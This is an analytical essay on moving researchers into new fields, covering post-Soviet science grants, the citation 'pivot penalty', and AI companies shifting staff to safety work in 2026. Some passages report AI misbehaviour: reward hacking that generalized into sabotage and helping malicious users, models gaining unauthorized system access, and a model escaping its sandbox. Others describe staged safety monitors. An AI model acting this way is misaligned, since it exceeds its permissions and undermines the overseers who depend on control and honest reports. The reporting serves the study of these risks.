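Outside Moscow, the grant raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1998–2002 by an estimated 62 percentage points. In Moscow, it had no measurable effect on whether people stayed in science. Living costs were higher there, and scientists had more opportunities for other work or funding. Career grants in AI safety are probably closer to the Moscow case, because applicants may have well-paid alternatives.

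The grant seems to have kept some Moscow scientists in the country. Among those who kept publishing, it reduced emigration by an estimated 32 percentage points. That estimate is hard to take literally, because in the full sample only about 10% of the scientists just below the cutoff emigrated.

The team grants had the opposite effect. Leaders of funded teams published about 8% more than similar scientists without a team grant and were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli thinks staying productive kept them employable abroad. A donor may therefore need one kind of grant to preserve a scientist's career and another to keep the scientist in the country.

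The study is strong evidence that small sums can keep researchers working when their funding collapses. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, recommend similar grants for Ukrainian scientists on this basis. But the estimates apply to people near the three-paper minimum, and more productive scientists might have stayed in research anyway. The recipients were basic scientists rather than weapons designers, and they had promised to continue their existing work, so Ganguli could not test whether a grant helps someone move to a new subject.

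### Project contracts for weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center, based in Moscow, was intended for people with weapons expertise. Russia, the United States and other governments agreed to set it up in November 1992. It funded specific research projects in civilian fields, such as nuclear reactor safety, environmental cleanup and vaccines, rather than rewarding past publications.

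A weapons scientist could therefore take on civilian work without leaving the institute, in effect an in-house transfer funded by foreign governments. The center could also pay people directly rather than through the institute. For projects it handled for the US Energy Department, participants filled in forms about their weapons experience, and the center then sent tax-free payments to their personal bank accounts.

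These contracts were far larger than Soros's emergency grants. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* counts more than 2,700 projects and over $850 million in grants, an average of about $315,000 per project. The center had a staff of around 170 and dealt with more than 700 institutes, according to The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs*. Its clients came to include companies such as Boeing and Bayer, so some scientists worked for customers who might give them more work later.

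### Asking scientists whether they would leave

For about a decade, donors had little idea whether this money made weapons experts less likely to help a hostile government. Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in a PONARS Eurasia memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective. They carried out a survey to find out.

In 2002 and 2003, Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that a fifth of the participants would consider working in a "rogue" state. In a lecture, Ball gave the figure as 21% and named the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

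Only 12% of grant recipients would consider it, compared with 25% of the others. (If half of the sample had grants, these figures average 18.5% rather than 21%. The lecture preceded publication, and its percentages may refer to slightly different groups.) Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than people who had only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing, but past work on weapons made no difference.

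Ball concluded that "the programs work." The survey does not fully support that conclusion, because grants did not go to scientists at random. The winners may have had better proposals, more foreign colleagues or fewer money problems, and may have been less interested in Iran before they applied. Unsuccessful applicants would have been a fairer comparison group, since they had also wanted a grant, but the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied.

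Scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea might also refuse an actual offer, and someone with a real offer has good reason not to tell a researcher about it. Grant recipients may have been especially careful in their answers, because the science center's own program paid for the survey. Ball's employer, Livermore, was also one of the laboratories running American projects with Russian scientists.

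The survey also missed some of the people Western governments worried about most, because Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes. The sample came instead from other laboratories whose research could be relevant to weapons. Scientists could also spread their knowledge without leaving the country. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the problem had increasingly become the training of foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998, for instance, the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg.

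The grants may still have worked. The gap between 12% and 25% is what one would expect if they had, and 61% of respondents said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more research with civilian uses. But the survey cannot show how many people the grants kept from leaving, and one expert in the right specialty could matter more than the average.

### Commercial partners through the American laboratories

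A project contract lasts only as long as the donor keeps paying. The US Energy Department wanted scientists to have employers that could survive without aid, so in 1994 it started a program later named Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The program was meant to supplement weapons scientists' salaries in the short term and create private-sector jobs for them in the long term.

A typical project involved a Russian institute, an American company and one of the department's national laboratories. The laboratory submitted the proposal, and a coalition of American companies reviewed its commercial prospects. The company then signed the same kind of cooperative research agreement that the weapons laboratories were using in the United States, and shared the cost. If the technology sold, the company might pay for further work or production in Russia.

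The American laboratories received a large share of the money. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) was the first independent review of the program. According to Internet Scout's summary, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, GAO examined 79 projects and found that 63% of the funding had been spent in the United States. GAO wanted more of the money to reach the former Soviet Union, better information about who received it, and an end to projects without commercial potential.

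The Energy Department accepted this advice. It limited the laboratories to 35% of each project's budget, stopped funding basic research and arranged for direct, tax-free payments to scientists. Congress also barred the program from paying people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

### Jobs in the closed cities

A second program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, began in September 1998. Ten closed cities, which public maps did not show until 1992, formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. About 122,000 of their 760,000 inhabitants worked for the main nuclear enterprises. Russia planned to shrink the complex and thought the cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years.

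The Energy Department started with three of the cities. By the end of 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, about 70% of it in the United States, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). The national laboratories spent $10.7 million, and 41% of that, about $4.4 million, went to overhead, almost as much as the $4.7 million spent in Russia.

Department officials replied that these were start-up costs. They said that doing business in the closed cities was difficult and that they expected the laboratories' role to shrink as private investors took over. To save money, they had already negotiated lower overhead at one site and moved some projects to headquarters. Russia's first deputy minister for atomic energy had expected Russia to receive about 65% of the funds and wanted to know where the rest had gone. Congress then told the department to spend no more than 49% of the program's 2001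 budget in the United States.

The department credited the program with about 370 jobs, roughly 1% of what Russia thought it needed. Most were part-time, and Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists involved were still working on weapons and drawing a government salary. About half of the 26 projects weren't designed to create jobs. They paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges, which the department thought would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the industry officials GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest.

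About 40% of the work came from one project, the Open Computing Center in Sarov, the city with Russia's main weapons design institute. Weapons scientists and programmers already knew how to simulate physical processes on a computer, and the center tried to sell that skill to civilian customers. An international bank ordered a pilot version of electronic banking software. An American engineering firm tested four programmers on problems about fluid flow in engines and turbines, trained them in the United States and signed a commercial contract in March 2001.

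Most of the center's work, however, was research for Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in the same US department that funded the program. A Los Alamos official said the research had not directly benefited the laboratory but had made the Russian staff more attractive to Western businesses. The center's director hoped it could support itself within seven years.

The other promising project was at Avangard, a weapons assembly plant in Sarov that had also made kidney dialysis machines for several years. The Energy Department helped convert some of its buildings for civilian production, and a Western company planned to make dialysis supplies there. The company expected to employ about 150 weapons workers full-time and perhaps 1,000 eventually. The plant had relevant experience and the company already had a market, but production had not begun when GAO described the plan. GAO's report also describes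 a successful business in Sarov that had started without US government help, so investment was possible there without the program.

GAO recommended that the department drop projects that did not serve the program's basic goals, reduce the laboratories' costs and consider merging the two programs. The department agreed, and put both under common management in 2002. The Nuclear Cities Initiative's agreement with Russia later expired, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

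### Who got paid, and which jobs existed

The older program continued, and by April 2007 the Energy Department was reporting that the program had supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) concluded that the department had overstated both.

GAO found complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid about 6,450 people. More than half claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, making them too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Some of these payments may have come before Congress changed the rules, and people who did secret work may not have wanted to declare it on a foreign form. A civilian project can also need technicians and young researchers, not only former weapons designers. Even with these explanations, the department's total is not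 a count of weapons scientists.

Officials at 10 Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the program's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked whether the program had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists (Bellona, 2008).

The department got its job numbers from a yearly survey of the participating American companies and from the institutes' reports. It accepted these in good faith and did not check them. GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects that the department considered commercial successes and could not confirm many of the jobs. The department credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but officials there said they had employed only 160 people, mostly part-time. The officials couldn't account for jobs that other institutes might have created in the same projects.

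The remaining jobs may have existed, since a company can hire people and keep poor records, but nobody knew how many there were. The department's officials conceded that the program based its targets on a 1991 estimate of the number of Soviet weapons scientists. The program had no criteria for deciding when a scientist or an institute no longer needed help, and it had meanwhile expanded to Iraq and Libya.

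### Keeping a scientist compared with creating a job

Soros's emergency grants and the first two years of the Nuclear Cities Initiative cost almost the same. Soros's foundation spent about $14 million on more than 28,000 grants of $500 and about $2 million on team grants, not counting administration. The Initiative spent $15.9 million, or about $43,000 for each of its mostly part-time jobs. For scientists near the eligibility cutoff, Ganguli's estimate implies that the foundation spent about $1,200 for each additional person still publishing five to nine years later.

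The comparison unfairly favors the grants, because a permanent job is worth much more than a single payment and the jobs program was just starting. But the grants also cost much less because they had to change so little. The scientists already had a laboratory, colleagues and a research problem, and mainly lacked a salary. A new business needed a product, customers, investors and permission for foreigners to enter a closed city. Project delays and repeated reviews left the older jobs program with large unspent balances, while the foundation had paid its first grants within four months.

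The grants could only provide temporary support, however. The foundation closed in 1999, and its recipients still depended on their old institutes and whatever the Russian state or other donors would pay. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, which had been funding projects there since the 1990s. The grants helped most when scientists' old employers survived the crisis. Scientists whose institutes had no future needed new employers, and a grant could at most support them while they looked.

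The commercial programs had the right goal for such people, but the audits found that they created few lasting employers. The programs often worked like grants, adding to the pay of scientists who stayed at their institutes. They may have kept some people from leaving the country or giving up research, but nobody studied their recipients the way Ganguli studied the foundation's.

Paying people at weapons institutes also helped the institutes survive. A critic of the science center told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the money did. A defender in the same article credited the center with building a civilian research community almost from scratch, which is an exaggeration because the Academy of Sciences had done civilian research for decades. But scientists in the closed cities had few other civilian customers, and many could take the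 center's contracts only because they still had an institute to work in.

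## What a change of subject costs a researcher, and which safety tasks lie closest

Ganguli's study of Soros's emergency grants could not show how much a scientist loses by changing subject. Other researchers have tried to measure that loss, mostly by following scientists' papers and grant applications. They call a move away from one's earlier work a pivot. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 and found that the further scientists moved, the less other scientists cited the resulting papers.

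### Measuring the distance of a move

A paper's references show which literature its authors were using. Hill and colleagues counted how often a new paper cited each journal, and made the same count for the author's papers from the previous three years. If *p* is the list of counts for the past papers and *n* is the list for the new one, then

pivot size = 1 − (*p* · *n*) ÷ (|*p*| |*n*|)

The product *p* · *n* is large when the same journals dominate both lists. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists stops a long bibliography from affecting the result. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before has a pivot size of 0, and one that cites none of them has a pivot size of 1.

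Suppose 80% of an author's past references went to journal A and 20% to journal B. A new paper that splits its references evenly between A and B has a pivot size of 0.14. If it instead splits them evenly between A and a journal the author has never cited, the pivot size is 0.31.

Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer. Almost all preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

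Hill and colleagues also looked at researchers who entered a new field, using a scheme that divides science into 22 fields. Their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, and their chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for citations fell by about 40%. Capabilities research and most technical safety work belong to the same field in this scheme, so a move between them would usually be a smaller pivot.

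The pattern also appears outside universities, across 1.8 million US patents, many of them by corporate inventors whose employers choose what they work on. Patents further from an inventor's earlier work added less to the company's stock market value on the day the government granted them.

### How much of the penalty comes from moving

People who pivot a lot may differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher. The penalty shrank by a third to almost a half, depending on the sample, so a good part of the raw gap reflects differences between researchers. The rest could still have causes other than the pivot itself, since a researcher may change subject because the old one has stopped producing results.

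Retractions offered a better test because they give scientists who had been building on the withdrawn paper a reason to look for another topic. The study compared researchers who had cited a retracted paper more than once, but had not written it, with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 and their chance of a top-5% paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

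If pivoting caused the whole drop, the penalty per unit of distance would be about four times as large as in the same-researcher comparison. But a retraction can hurt people in other ways, for example by discrediting their whole line of research. Forced moves may also carry a larger penalty than voluntary ones, and most capabilities researchers would move voluntarily.

An outside reviewer questioned an earlier version of the paper for measuring distance by journal rather than by field, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain the result (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). Hill and colleagues found a penalty when they used 154 fields instead of journals, and when they counted citations over two, five or ten years.

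The penalty is harder to measure in computer science because the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so someone who cites the same conference every year can appear to be changing subject. Three small computing fields show no penalty, including distributed computing, which covers much of what pretraining and inference engineers do. The larger computing fields do show a penalty, but its size is less certain for machine-learning researchers than for researchers in fields such as chemistry.

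### What softens the fall

Papers by larger teams and by people working with new collaborators tend to have more impact. But large pivots still do worse than small ones within each of these groups, and also among papers with and without grant funding. A good team can therefore improve a newcomer's prospects, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage of moving far from their earlier work.

The evidence on seniority is mixed. Across all researchers, the penalty grows very slightly with each year of experience. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the estimated penalty was larger for people in their first three years than for those with ten or more, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which group's penalty is larger. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that specializing brought more citations per paper, but that this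 benefit was smaller for experienced scientists. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that highly productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years and more than average later. These results give some reason to think that senior researchers can move with less harm to their careers than recent graduates, who have the least to give up but also no reputation to draw on.

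*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programs at one American university. An average-sized change of discipline lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Students who changed discipline also took longer to graduate, but they published and were cited about as much as their classmates. Knowing someone in the new field may make the change easier.

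The admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the new field. That difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on two others. Applicants with such a recommender may also have already worked in the field.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, compared these topics with scientists' earlier publications to find out who applied. Money attracted some applicants, but how close the topic was to their previous work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic affected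 the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Myers estimated that it would take about four times the usual funding to get a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation further away, which is a fairly small change. An abstract of the draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the difference at $1 million a year.

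In one of Myers's examples, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be roughly one step further, but still within research on vaccines for viruses.

An AI safety funder probably won't need exactly four times as much. The $1 million pays for research rather than a raise. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can use the same chips for safety work. Officials also tend to use these requests for neglected topics, which scientists may dislike for reasons other than the distance from their current work. The estimate describes scientists who were content with their subject, while a researcher who thinks capabilities work is dangerous already wants to leave it.

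The comparison between distance and money is more useful because, if it holds in AI, a funder would attract more people by offering safety projects close to their current work than by paying more for distant ones. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted scientists who were more productive, which may have more than offset the grants' higher cost.

### Mathematicians pushed out of their fields

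More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union after it collapsed, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in certain fields, such as differential equations, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new competitors while others had few. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this difference to study what makes researchers change subject.

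They called the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". Before the influx, Americans who had started out in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers in American-style fields. By 2005 the proportion was about half. The most prolific mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields, possibly because they gained more from having brilliant new colleagues.

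The delay before a mathematician's first paper in the new group of fields also grew.

| First paper in the other group of fields | Wait since previous paper, before 1992 | Wait since previous paper, after 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Started in a Soviet-style field | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Started in an American-style field | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

Some of these waits would have been long anyway. After adjusting for experience and for lasting differences between people, Borjas and Doran estimate that switching added nine or ten months to a mathematician's usual wait between papers before 1992. After 1992, it added about two years for people leaving Soviet-style fields and just over one year for the others. They warn that the long wait may instead have led to the switch, because a mathematician who has gone years without a result may decide to try something else.

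One explanation for the longer delays is congestion, with many people leaving the same specialty and trying to enter the same few new ones. AI safety could have this problem if a company moved dozens of people into it at once, since they would all need projects and someone to teach them.

Staying in a crowded field also hurt careers. In an earlier paper, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviet newcomers' published less and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. These losses came from competition, so they don't measure the effect of changing subject. By contrast, demand for capabilities researchers' old specialty is growing.

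### What citations miss

Hill and colleagues illustrate a large pivot with a researcher who went from studying crime to forecasting the spread of COVID-19, a pivot of 0.95, close to the maximum. But one of the researcher's earlier papers was about self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely. The same mathematics can describe burglaries and infections, so the researcher probably changed the literature they drew on more than their methods. A pretraining engineer who starts removing dangerous biology from training data would also begin citing journals new to them while using the same tools.

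Citations also don't measure most of what an engineer does inside an AI company. A filter that stops harmful requests may never appear in a paper, and the company may keep the details secret because publishing them would help people get around it. A better measure of what such an engineer loses by changing subject would be the months it takes to become fully useful again.

A move that lowers a researcher's citations can still raise the value of their work. If it cuts the chance of an influential paper by 40%, as in the change of field described earlier, the expected value rises as long as an influential paper on the new subject is worth more than about 1.67 times as much as one on the old subject (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1). Someone who considers capabilities research harmful would give it a negative value, so a penalty of this size couldn't make staying the better choice. The researcher's employer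 may value the two subjects differently.

### Why a young field may be easier to enter

Newcomers to an established field compete with people who have spent decades building expertise and contacts, but in a field only a few years old, nobody has had time to get far ahead.

COVID-19 research is a good test because nobody had studied the disease before 2020. Among other papers published that year, larger pivots were associated with lower-impact journals in about 90% of fields. Among COVID papers, this was true in only about 60% of fields. This suggests that the size of the pivot mattered less on a new subject, but some of these fields had as few as 20 COVID papers, so chance would have produced some exceptions. Across all COVID papers, the penalty for larger pivots remained.

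Some parts of AI safety are new. Companies have only recently had to monitor AI agents that work for hours without supervision, so a newcomer to that work might catch up with the specialists within months. Alignment theory has an older literature and more established researchers. A young field also has fewer people who can train newcomers, which could offset some of the advantage.

### Safety tasks closest to each specialty

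The table pairs three kinds of capabilities work with safety tasks that use many of the same skills. The pairings are judgments based on what the jobs involve, since the studies above did not measure how far apart subjects within AI are.

| Current work | Safety task | What carries over | What the person must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Filtering dangerous material from training data | Processing text at scale, training classifiers, running controlled comparisons | Which knowledge is dangerous, and how someone might restore it |
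| Pretraining | Finding out how training data affects a model's behavior | Designing data mixtures, training small models cheaply | Measuring honesty or deception instead of prediction error |
| Reinforcement learning | Studying how models cheat their reward | Building tasks and scoring, spotting suspicious results | Testing whether cheating changes behavior elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning | Evaluating models for dangerous abilities | Writing tasks that a computer can score, getting the best performance from a model | Estimating rare failures, recognizing when a model behaves differently because it is being tested |
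| Reinforcement learning | Training models on work that people can't fully check | Running training, designing rewards | Working with unreliable judges |
| Inference | Running safety monitors on every request | Reducing cost and delay, serving many users at once | The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks |
| Inference | Recording a model's internal activity for interpretability research | Knowledge of how the model runs, managing memory | What interpretability researchers want to find out |
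| Inference | Protecting model weights | Knowledge of the servers where the weights are stored | Professional security practice |

Everyone in the table would also have to get used to caring about the worst case. The last task is probably the furthest from the person's current work, because security is a separate profession and knowing the servers is only a start.

**Pretraining.** O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological weapons from a training set and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach the missing knowledge back using 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. But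 a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

Most of this project was ordinary pretraining work, including the pipeline, the classifiers and the comparison runs. The unfamiliar parts were deciding what to remove, which needs advice from biologists, and attacking the finished model. A pretraining engineer normally wants a model to learn as much as possible from its data, but here uses the same tools to keep it from learning certain things.

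**Reinforcement learning** engineers already work to prevent reward hacking. The safety question is what else a model learns from cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code in unrelated tests.

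Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which seemed to stop it from generalizing the habit to other situations. An engineer who knows how to build training tasks could join this research quickly, but would have to examine much more than the model's score.

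This close fit has a drawback, because a model that stops cheating also becomes a better programmer. The same work can therefore advance capabilities and help sell the product. A researcher who leaves a reinforcement learning team because of what it builds may still help build it by taking the nearest safety task. Filtering out knowledge of weapons has less of this problem, since few customers would pay for that knowledge.

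**Inference.** A safety monitor has to check an enormous number of requests without making the service slow or expensive. Engineers often solve this with two stages. A cheap check screens everything, and a more capable one examines only what looks suspicious. If the cheap check costs 1% as much as producing an answer, the capable one costs 50%, and 5% of requests go on to it, monitoring adds 3.5% to the total cost instead of 50%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

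Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its first stage reuses the main model's calculations, and the complete system cost about one-fortieth as much to run as the company's single-stage version. An inference engineer would recognize nearly all of the techniques. But people try to get past a monitor, so a shortcut that is harmless for ordinary users may let an attacker through.

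### What hiring managers find scarce

In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Many organizations had money and plenty of junior applicants but no one with time to train them, so they mostly hired people who could work independently from the start.

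An experienced capabilities researcher has some of the skills these organizations lack. The interviewees wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase and coordinate with other teams, which engineers at AI companies do every day. They also valued "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones. Taste may carry over less well, because someone who knows which experiments will improve a model may not know which ones will show whether it is safe.

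The interviewees also relied heavily on references from safety researchers they trusted, and a capabilities researcher may not know any of them. Similarly, PhD applicants had an advantage if someone in the new field recommended them. A short joint project with a safety team could provide such a reference before the researcher has to give up anything.

People who already work at a leading AI company have an easier route to some safety jobs. According to MATS Research, these companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts it into products, and they fill the engineering jobs largely from existing staff, who know the systems. An engineer in one of these jobs might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at programming or following instructions, a kind of problem familiar to people from capabilities teams.

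The organizations also expected AI to take over much of the routine work of running experiments. Several interviewees found that senior engineers used AI tools far better than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. Most of the technical organizations expected that within two years they would place more value on people who can start new lines of research. Someone whose main strength is running experiments quickly might therefore find a job now but need different skills soon.

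Twenty-three interviews are a small sample. MATS Research chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and presents the result as a summary of impressions, without saying how many people held each view. The interviews were mainly about how training programs like its own can better prepare candidates for AI safety jobs, and did not compare capabilities researchers with other applicants. MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions in its similar 2024 report held up. The reported shortage of supervisors is more believable than the forecasts because the interviewees were describing their own hiring.

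### A near task or a far one

A hypothetical reinforcement learning engineer can either study reward hacking or move into protecting model weights.

In the reward hacking job, the engineer works at half speed for four months and so loses two months of output. In the security job, the engineer spends six months learning, with no useful output, and then a year at half speed, losing 12 months in total. That is slightly more than the nine or ten months that switching added to the wait between papers for mathematicians before 1992, though that wait is only a rough guide to lost output.

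If the engineer stays in safety work for *T* months, the near task gives *T* − 2 months of full output and the far task gives *T* − 12. The far task is the better choice if a month of full output on it is worth more than (*T* − 2) ÷ (*T* − 12) times a month on the near task.

| Time in safety work | Output from the near task | Output from the far task | How much more a month of the far task must be worth |
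|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 16 months | 6 months | 2.7 times |
| 3 years | 34 months | 24 months | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 118 months | 108 months | 1.1 times |

An engineer planning for ten years should choose whichever work is more useful, because the learning period hardly matters over that time. It matters a great deal over 18 months, so anyone who expects the most important safety work to happen soon, or expects AI to change these jobs within a few years, has a reason to prefer the task closest to their current work.

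Side effects can change the answer. If the reward hacking work also advanced capabilities, and the engineer thought this canceled 30% of its value, three years of it would be worth 23.8 months instead of 34, almost the same as the 24 months from the security job. Good supervision would also narrow the gap. If an experienced colleague halved the time needed to learn security, the security job would give 30 months of output over three years, and each month would need to be worth only 1.13 times as much as a month on reward hacking to match it, before counting side effects.

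## AI companies that moved their own staff to safety work in 2026

How long people will stay in safety work is one of the least certain facts about the transfers that AI companies made in 2026. This matters because an engineer who returns to a capabilities team after six weeks may barely have learned the new job, while one who plans to stay ten years has time for a slow start. Anthropic gave rough numbers of people, while OpenAI described its shift toward safety mostly in terms of training runs and computing power.

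### Anthropic's two transfers

In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also disclosed two staff transfers, which Rojas describes.

| | First transfer | Second transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People | Dozens of technical employees | More than 100 |
| Old teams | Reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | The same |
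| New work | Alignment and security | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| Timing | In the months before the announcement | Under way at the announcement |
| Length | "The indefinite future" | Unclear |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation for the pause. He said Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and that it wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

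Earlier in the year, however, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company changed its containment and monitoring in response. The transferred staff went into the same kinds of work, so the incidents may have influenced the first transfer even if they did not cause the delay.

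### What the transferred staff were promised

Rojas reports which teams people left and what they moved to, but not whether they volunteered, who manages them now, what happens to their pay, or whether they can go back.

Having a choice probably matters most to the staff being moved. A reinforcement learning engineer who has worried about reward hacking for years might welcome the move, while a colleague assigned to security might see it as an interruption.

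An in-house transfer makes it easy to keep someone's salary the same, but pay also depends on promotions. Someone promoted for making training faster may have little to show at the next review if they spend their first months in safety mostly learning. The company could help by judging new arrivals on different terms for a year, or by letting a safety manager write the review.

Reporting lines affect how long a transfer lasts. If transferred engineers still report to the head of pretraining, that person can call them back when the next training run begins. A right to return protects employees who are bad at safety work or dislike it, but it also makes the transfer easier for the company to undo.

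"The indefinite future" means only that Anthropic has set no end date. Rojas uses the phrase for the first group, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the second. If the second group goes back when pretraining starts, most of its members will have spent about six weeks on safety work. The previous section's example of a nearby task, in which an engineer works at half speed for the first four months, gives a rough idea of how much 100 people could do in that time.

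| Time in safety work | Output from 100 people, in years of full-speed work |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 |
| 6 months | 33 |
| 1 year | 83 |
| 2 years | 183 |

A one-year transfer would produce about 14 times as much as a six-week one. The gap could be larger, because existing safety staff would have to stop their own work to teach more than 100 newcomers at once. Some short assignments would still make sense. For example, an inference engineer might need only a few weeks to make a monitor cheaper to run.

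One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be moving on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. In that case, some pretraining staff would have been between runs, and the company would have given up little by lending them to safety teams. Another reader replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were fake.

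The first transfer is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up. It began before the announcement, has no end date, and included reinforcement learning and inference staff, whose work continues between pretraining runs.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI slowed down three months before Anthropic, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment for running potentially unsafe code). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety.

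OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown. One was the escape, which led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold indefinitely while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

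The post doesn't give the number of people who changed jobs or the length of any reassignment. It mentions "substantial engineering work" to rebuild the research environment, but engineers could have done that without leaving their teams.

Some of OpenAI's researchers did take on new safety duties. The company expanded a monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
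2. If something looks suspicious, they pass it to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.
3. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

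A capabilities researcher who answers these pages keeps the same job, pay and project, so they give up almost nothing. But they also keep building the systems they may be worried about.

OpenAI's two-week pause might similarly have given reinforcement learning staff time for safety work without a formal transfer. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking, tampering with infrastructure, and difficult tasks that gave models no safe way to stop. People who build training tasks would be well placed to fix such problems.

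The shift in computing power is easier to see. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. When the company moved its experiments into more secure environments, it started with safety and alignment experiments, so the people working on them could resume sooner than many of their colleagues in capabilities.

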